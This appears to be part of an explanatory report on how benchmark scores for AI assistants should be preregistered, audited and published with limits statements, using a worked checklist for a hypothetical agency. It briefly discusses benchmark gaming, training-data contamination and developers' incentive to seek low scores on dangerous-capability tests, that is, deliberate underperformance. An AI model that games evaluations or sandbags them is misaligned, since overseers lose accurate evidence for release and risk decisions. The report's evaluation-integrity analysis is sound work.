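OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such decision. The model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also found that Astra could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI then placed the model in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, based on much broader evidence than the perfect score. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported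 in August that a new framework was coming, but the threshold OpenAI applied to Astra in September matches the 2025 version.

The law also leaves the choice of benchmark open. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Li and colleagues compared it with the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and with China's national standard GB/T 45654. All three call for documented evidence, but none requires a specific academic benchmark. The EU's code of practice for these models is stricter about quality, requiring evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (flaws in the test don't explain the result) and external validity (the result holds in real conditions), according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Other parts of the Act mention benchmarks in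 general, including for identifying models that pose systemic risks and measuring the accuracy of high-risk systems. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Public buyers mostly write their own requirements. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires them to state in the tender documents how they will judge bids, but it doesn't name any AI benchmark. Guidance for buyers is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) published a draft on AI evaluation in August and asked for comments from procurement specialists and others who read evaluation reports.

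The person who picks the benchmark is often a developer or buyer with an interest in the result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, argues that people already trust such tests too much. The researchers collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. They cite a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the chest drains used to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when images with chest drains were excluded.

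The review by Eriksson and colleagues offers evidence that the same faults recur across many fields. It can't show how often benchmarks fail, because they deliberately looked for papers that criticised benchmarks. They also report that benchmark documentation often explains how to use a dataset but leaves out its shortcomings, which a manager would need to know before relying on a score.

### Fixing the rules before the results

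Suppose an assistant scores 447 on the agency's 500 four-option questions, three short of the pass mark. Staff recheck the 53 questions it missed, find five wrong keys and raise its score to 452. Each correction is right, but the procedure is biased. If staff had also rechecked the 447 questions it got credit for, they might have found four where the assistant's answer and the key both followed an outdated rule. The score would then have been 448, and the assistant would have failed.

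The pass mark is open to the same pressure. A manager could argue that an assistant scoring 447 should pass because 447 is within the margin of error of the 450 pass mark. It is within the margin, but the same argument would fail an assistant that scored 453, and people are unlikely to use it against an assistant they favour. If the agency has already published the pass mark and the rules for correcting answer keys, nobody can change either to suit one assistant without others noticing.

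The agency should therefore preregister its test by publishing a dated plan that includes:

- the claim, the pass mark and the decision that depends on it
- the number of prompt layouts, and whether the average or the lowest score has to pass
- how unreadable answers count
- when staff may correct or remove a question, and for which assistants they will then recalculate scores
- what the agency will publish about assistants that fail
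- what it will stop claiming if it can't complete a planned check

The questions have to stay private, but the agency can still prove that it didn't change them. Software can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one letter of a file. With the plan, the agency publishes the hash of the file that holds its questions and answer keys. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches.

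Li and colleagues relied on the last item in the plan in their audit. In April 2026 they registered a measure called the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" and planned a human review to support it. They later dropped the review and, as their plan specified, renamed the measure the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew every claim about construct validity that had depended on the review. Without the plan, they could have kept the more impressive name and mentioned the missing review in an appendix.

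Preregistration can't make a bad plan good, and it shouldn't stop anyone from fixing a fault they discover later. OpenAI changed its cybersecurity test after seeing Astra's perfect score, and the new test gave better evidence. When the agency has to change its plan, it should explain the change, apply it to every assistant, and publish the scores from before and after.

Whether a developer is tempted to seek a high or low score depends on how the score will be used. A developer benefits from a high score for an advice assistant, but may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities because a high one can delay a release. The plan for a test of dangerous abilities should specify how hard the testers will try to get the model's best performance.

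### What to put in a limits statement

A limits statement is a published account of what a score can and cannot support, with the measured size of known faults. It should cover:

- supported and unsupported uses
- the people and places the test covers, and how concentrated its sources are
- the effects of length and format
- the error rate of the answer key, and the number of contested items
- the uncertainty in the score
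- conflicts of interest
- the version history, and the events that trigger a review or retirement

Several formats already cover parts of this. Model cards describe a model, datasheets describe a dataset, and BenchmarkCards describe how designers built and scored a benchmark. Every Eval Ever, a shared archive, stores the settings and results of individual test runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark descriptions and test runs with information about the models, so that a reader can trace a score to its source. For example, a reader can find that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by one testing company.

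The researchers applied the format to 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 published results. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation. Some of the rest may exist in places their software didn't search, but a buyer might not find it there either. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the reports left out at least one setting that another tester would need to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

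Official guidance overlaps with these formats. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the result's uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. In its draft guide to benchmark evaluations, NIST also asks for margins of error and for claims that stay within the scope of the test, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. In a separate report, NIST researchers describe statistical methods for estimating uncertainty, which they tried on 22 models and three benchmarks.

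The main gap for the agency's purpose is that ISED's guidance doesn't cover setting a threshold for each limit or naming the consequence of missing it. Evaluation Cards are deliberately permissive, so a card can be published with blank fields. The agency could use ISED's list for the text of its statement and add the thresholds and consequences itself.

#### Conflicts of interest

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark with many faulty problems, also shows that a conflict-of-interest line should list who paid for the problems, who owns them and who can see them and their solutions. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still being finalised, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's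 permission to disclose the company's involvement. When Epoch AI announced the partnership, it didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known which company was paying.

A reader comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's would want to know that only OpenAI had the answers, even though this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. The agency should therefore name who paid for the test, who owns it, and who has seen the questions and answers. It should also refuse any contract that lets a funder delay this disclosure.

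#### Publishing the questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test of public information similar to the agency's. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and scored the answers on five criteria, including factual accuracy, timeliness and consistency. Several chatbots presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact published all the questions and its own reference answers, so anyone can challenge them.

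The agency can't do the same, because it has to keep its questions private. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government testers, and to developers. The agency could publish 20 retired questions with their answer keys and let an outside auditor inspect the rest.

#### Versions and retirement

A score without a version number can mislead people after the agency corrects its answer keys. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends keeping the versions in an evaluation constant, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model. The agency should therefore state the version of the test and of the assistant with each result. If the company updates the assistant, the old pass no longer applies.

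An expiry date alone is a poor rule for deciding when to retire a benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the test could barely separate the leading models. These included 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those under two years old. Saturation matters less for a pass mark than for a ranking, since several assistants may deserve to pass. A change in benefit rules or a leak of the questions is a bigger risk for the agency, and either could happen the week after publication.

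OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the EU's rules. When it accepts a model's risks under this framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The agency can do the same by naming the events that would suspend its pass mark.

### The agency's completed checklist

All the results here are invented, like the benchmark. The agency has corrected the wrong keys it found and released version 2 of the test. It begins its statement with the uses:

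> The score supports choosing which assistants may enter a trial in the first country, where staff review every answer before it goes out. It does not support ending staff review in any country, approving advice about the other four countries' rules, or ranking assistants that have passed.

The agency fixed the thresholds in the table before any assistant took version 2.

| Check | Result | Threshold | Consequence |
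|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 400 questions on one country, 25 on each of four others | At least 100 per country | Pass mark applies only in the first country: 360 of its 400 questions |
| Answer key | 27 errors corrected; about 3 remain, possibly 12 | No more than 5 at the high end | Second audit before any answer goes out unreviewed |
| Contested items | 12 moved to the open section; 12 audited replacements added | None in the four-option test | Met |
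| Answer extraction | All 50 planted responses read correctly | 50 of 50 | Met; staff also check 300 responses from each assistant |
| Prompt layout | One assistant's scores varied by 17 questions across five layouts | No more than 11 | Every assistant takes all five; its lowest score must pass |
| Answer length, open questions | Judge preferred the padded answer in 121 of 200 pairs | 86 to 114 | No win rates until a new judge or prompt passes |
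| Uncertainty | 2.9 points either way at the pass mark | No more than 3 | Met; range printed beside every score |
| Conflicts of interest | Two advisers have worked for a bidder | None among those judging answers | Both advisers excluded from judging |
| Real enquiries | Not yet tested | Advisers reject no more than 8 of 300 | Staff keep reviewing every answer |
| Version and review | Version 2; keys checked last month | Checked within six months and since the last rule change | Pass mark suspended after a rule change or a leak |

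The agency cannot use the 90% pass mark to end staff review in all five countries, which is the decision the mark was meant to settle. It can use the mark in the first country to decide which assistants enter a trial. The assistant from the earlier example answered 368 of that country's 400 questions correctly (92%). It can enter the trial if its lowest score across the five layouts is at least 360 (90%).

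Staff can then stop reviewing the assistant's answers in the first country if, in the trial, advisers reject no more than eight of its answers to 300 real enquiries, and the second audit leaves no more than five likely errors in the answer key. The other four countries need at least 300 new questions between them, followed by their own trials. A total of 100 questions per country is a reasonable minimum, because an assistant that knew only 80% of a country's rules would then have less than a 1% chance of scoring at least 90%.

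### Objections to limits statements

#### Readers ignore caveats

A manager may read "368 out of 400" and skip the table. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns compliance staff that a passing score can create misplaced confidence. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to NIST's draft, points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into insurance, regulation and professional credentials. Many people who use scores in those fields won't have a technical background.

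The agency could make the limits part of the score by publishing "368 out of 400 on the first country's rules, version 2, for a reviewed trial only" wherever the number appears, but people can still shorten this when they repeat it. The agency has more control over its own procedures. Its approval form should offer no option to end review in the other four countries, and its software should send enquiries from those countries to staff, so that the limits apply even if nobody reads the statement.

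Another response is to publish no headline number. *EvalSafetyGap* argues for reporting a model's capabilities, its behaviour under safety tests and its developer's disclosures separately. The agency could publish a score for each country and no total. Li and colleagues go further and label a result "exploratory" or "ineligible" until it has passed all their checks. However, readers who want one number can calculate an average themselves, and they may again give most of the weight to the 400 questions from one country.

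The agency should test whether these formats work. It could show a sample result to 40 managers and ask whether staff may stop reviewing answers in the second country. If ten of them say yes, the agency should redesign the statement before it publishes a real score.

#### Candid designers lose attention

A benchmark that lists its faults may look worse than a rival that lists none. Eriksson and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that competition discourages developers from examining their own benchmarks thoroughly. Companies have also continued to report scores on benchmarks with known weaknesses, so they don't seem to choose a benchmark because its developers are open about its faults.

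Buyers can change this by asking every bidder for the same statement. If a bidder cites a benchmark, the agency can require the completed table and treat a blank line as a failed check. Leaving out an error rate would then hurt the bid more than reporting one of 1%. A large public buyer or a regulator might change the market this way, though one small agency won't.

Independent testing would also reduce reliance on candour. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has begun testing models on data they haven't seen before. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, so it won't yet help an agency choosing an advice assistant.

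#### Broad disclaimers protect only their authors

The warning "Results may not generalise to all settings" is true of every benchmark. The designers can point to it if an assistant fails, but it doesn't help a manager decide where to use one. A long list of such warnings can hide the serious limits among the trivial ones.

A useful limit is specific enough to change a decision. For example, a manager who reads "The test has only 25 questions on each of the other four countries, so staff must keep reviewing answers there" learns what to do and why. Some limits concern whether a high score and a low score are equally informative. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a model that passes them doesn't necessarily have that ability. Someone who knows this can take a low score as reassurance without treating a high one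 as proof of the ability.

Before publishing, the agency should ask, for each line, which decision would change if the result were different. If nobody can name one, staff should remove the line or measure something that would affect a decision.
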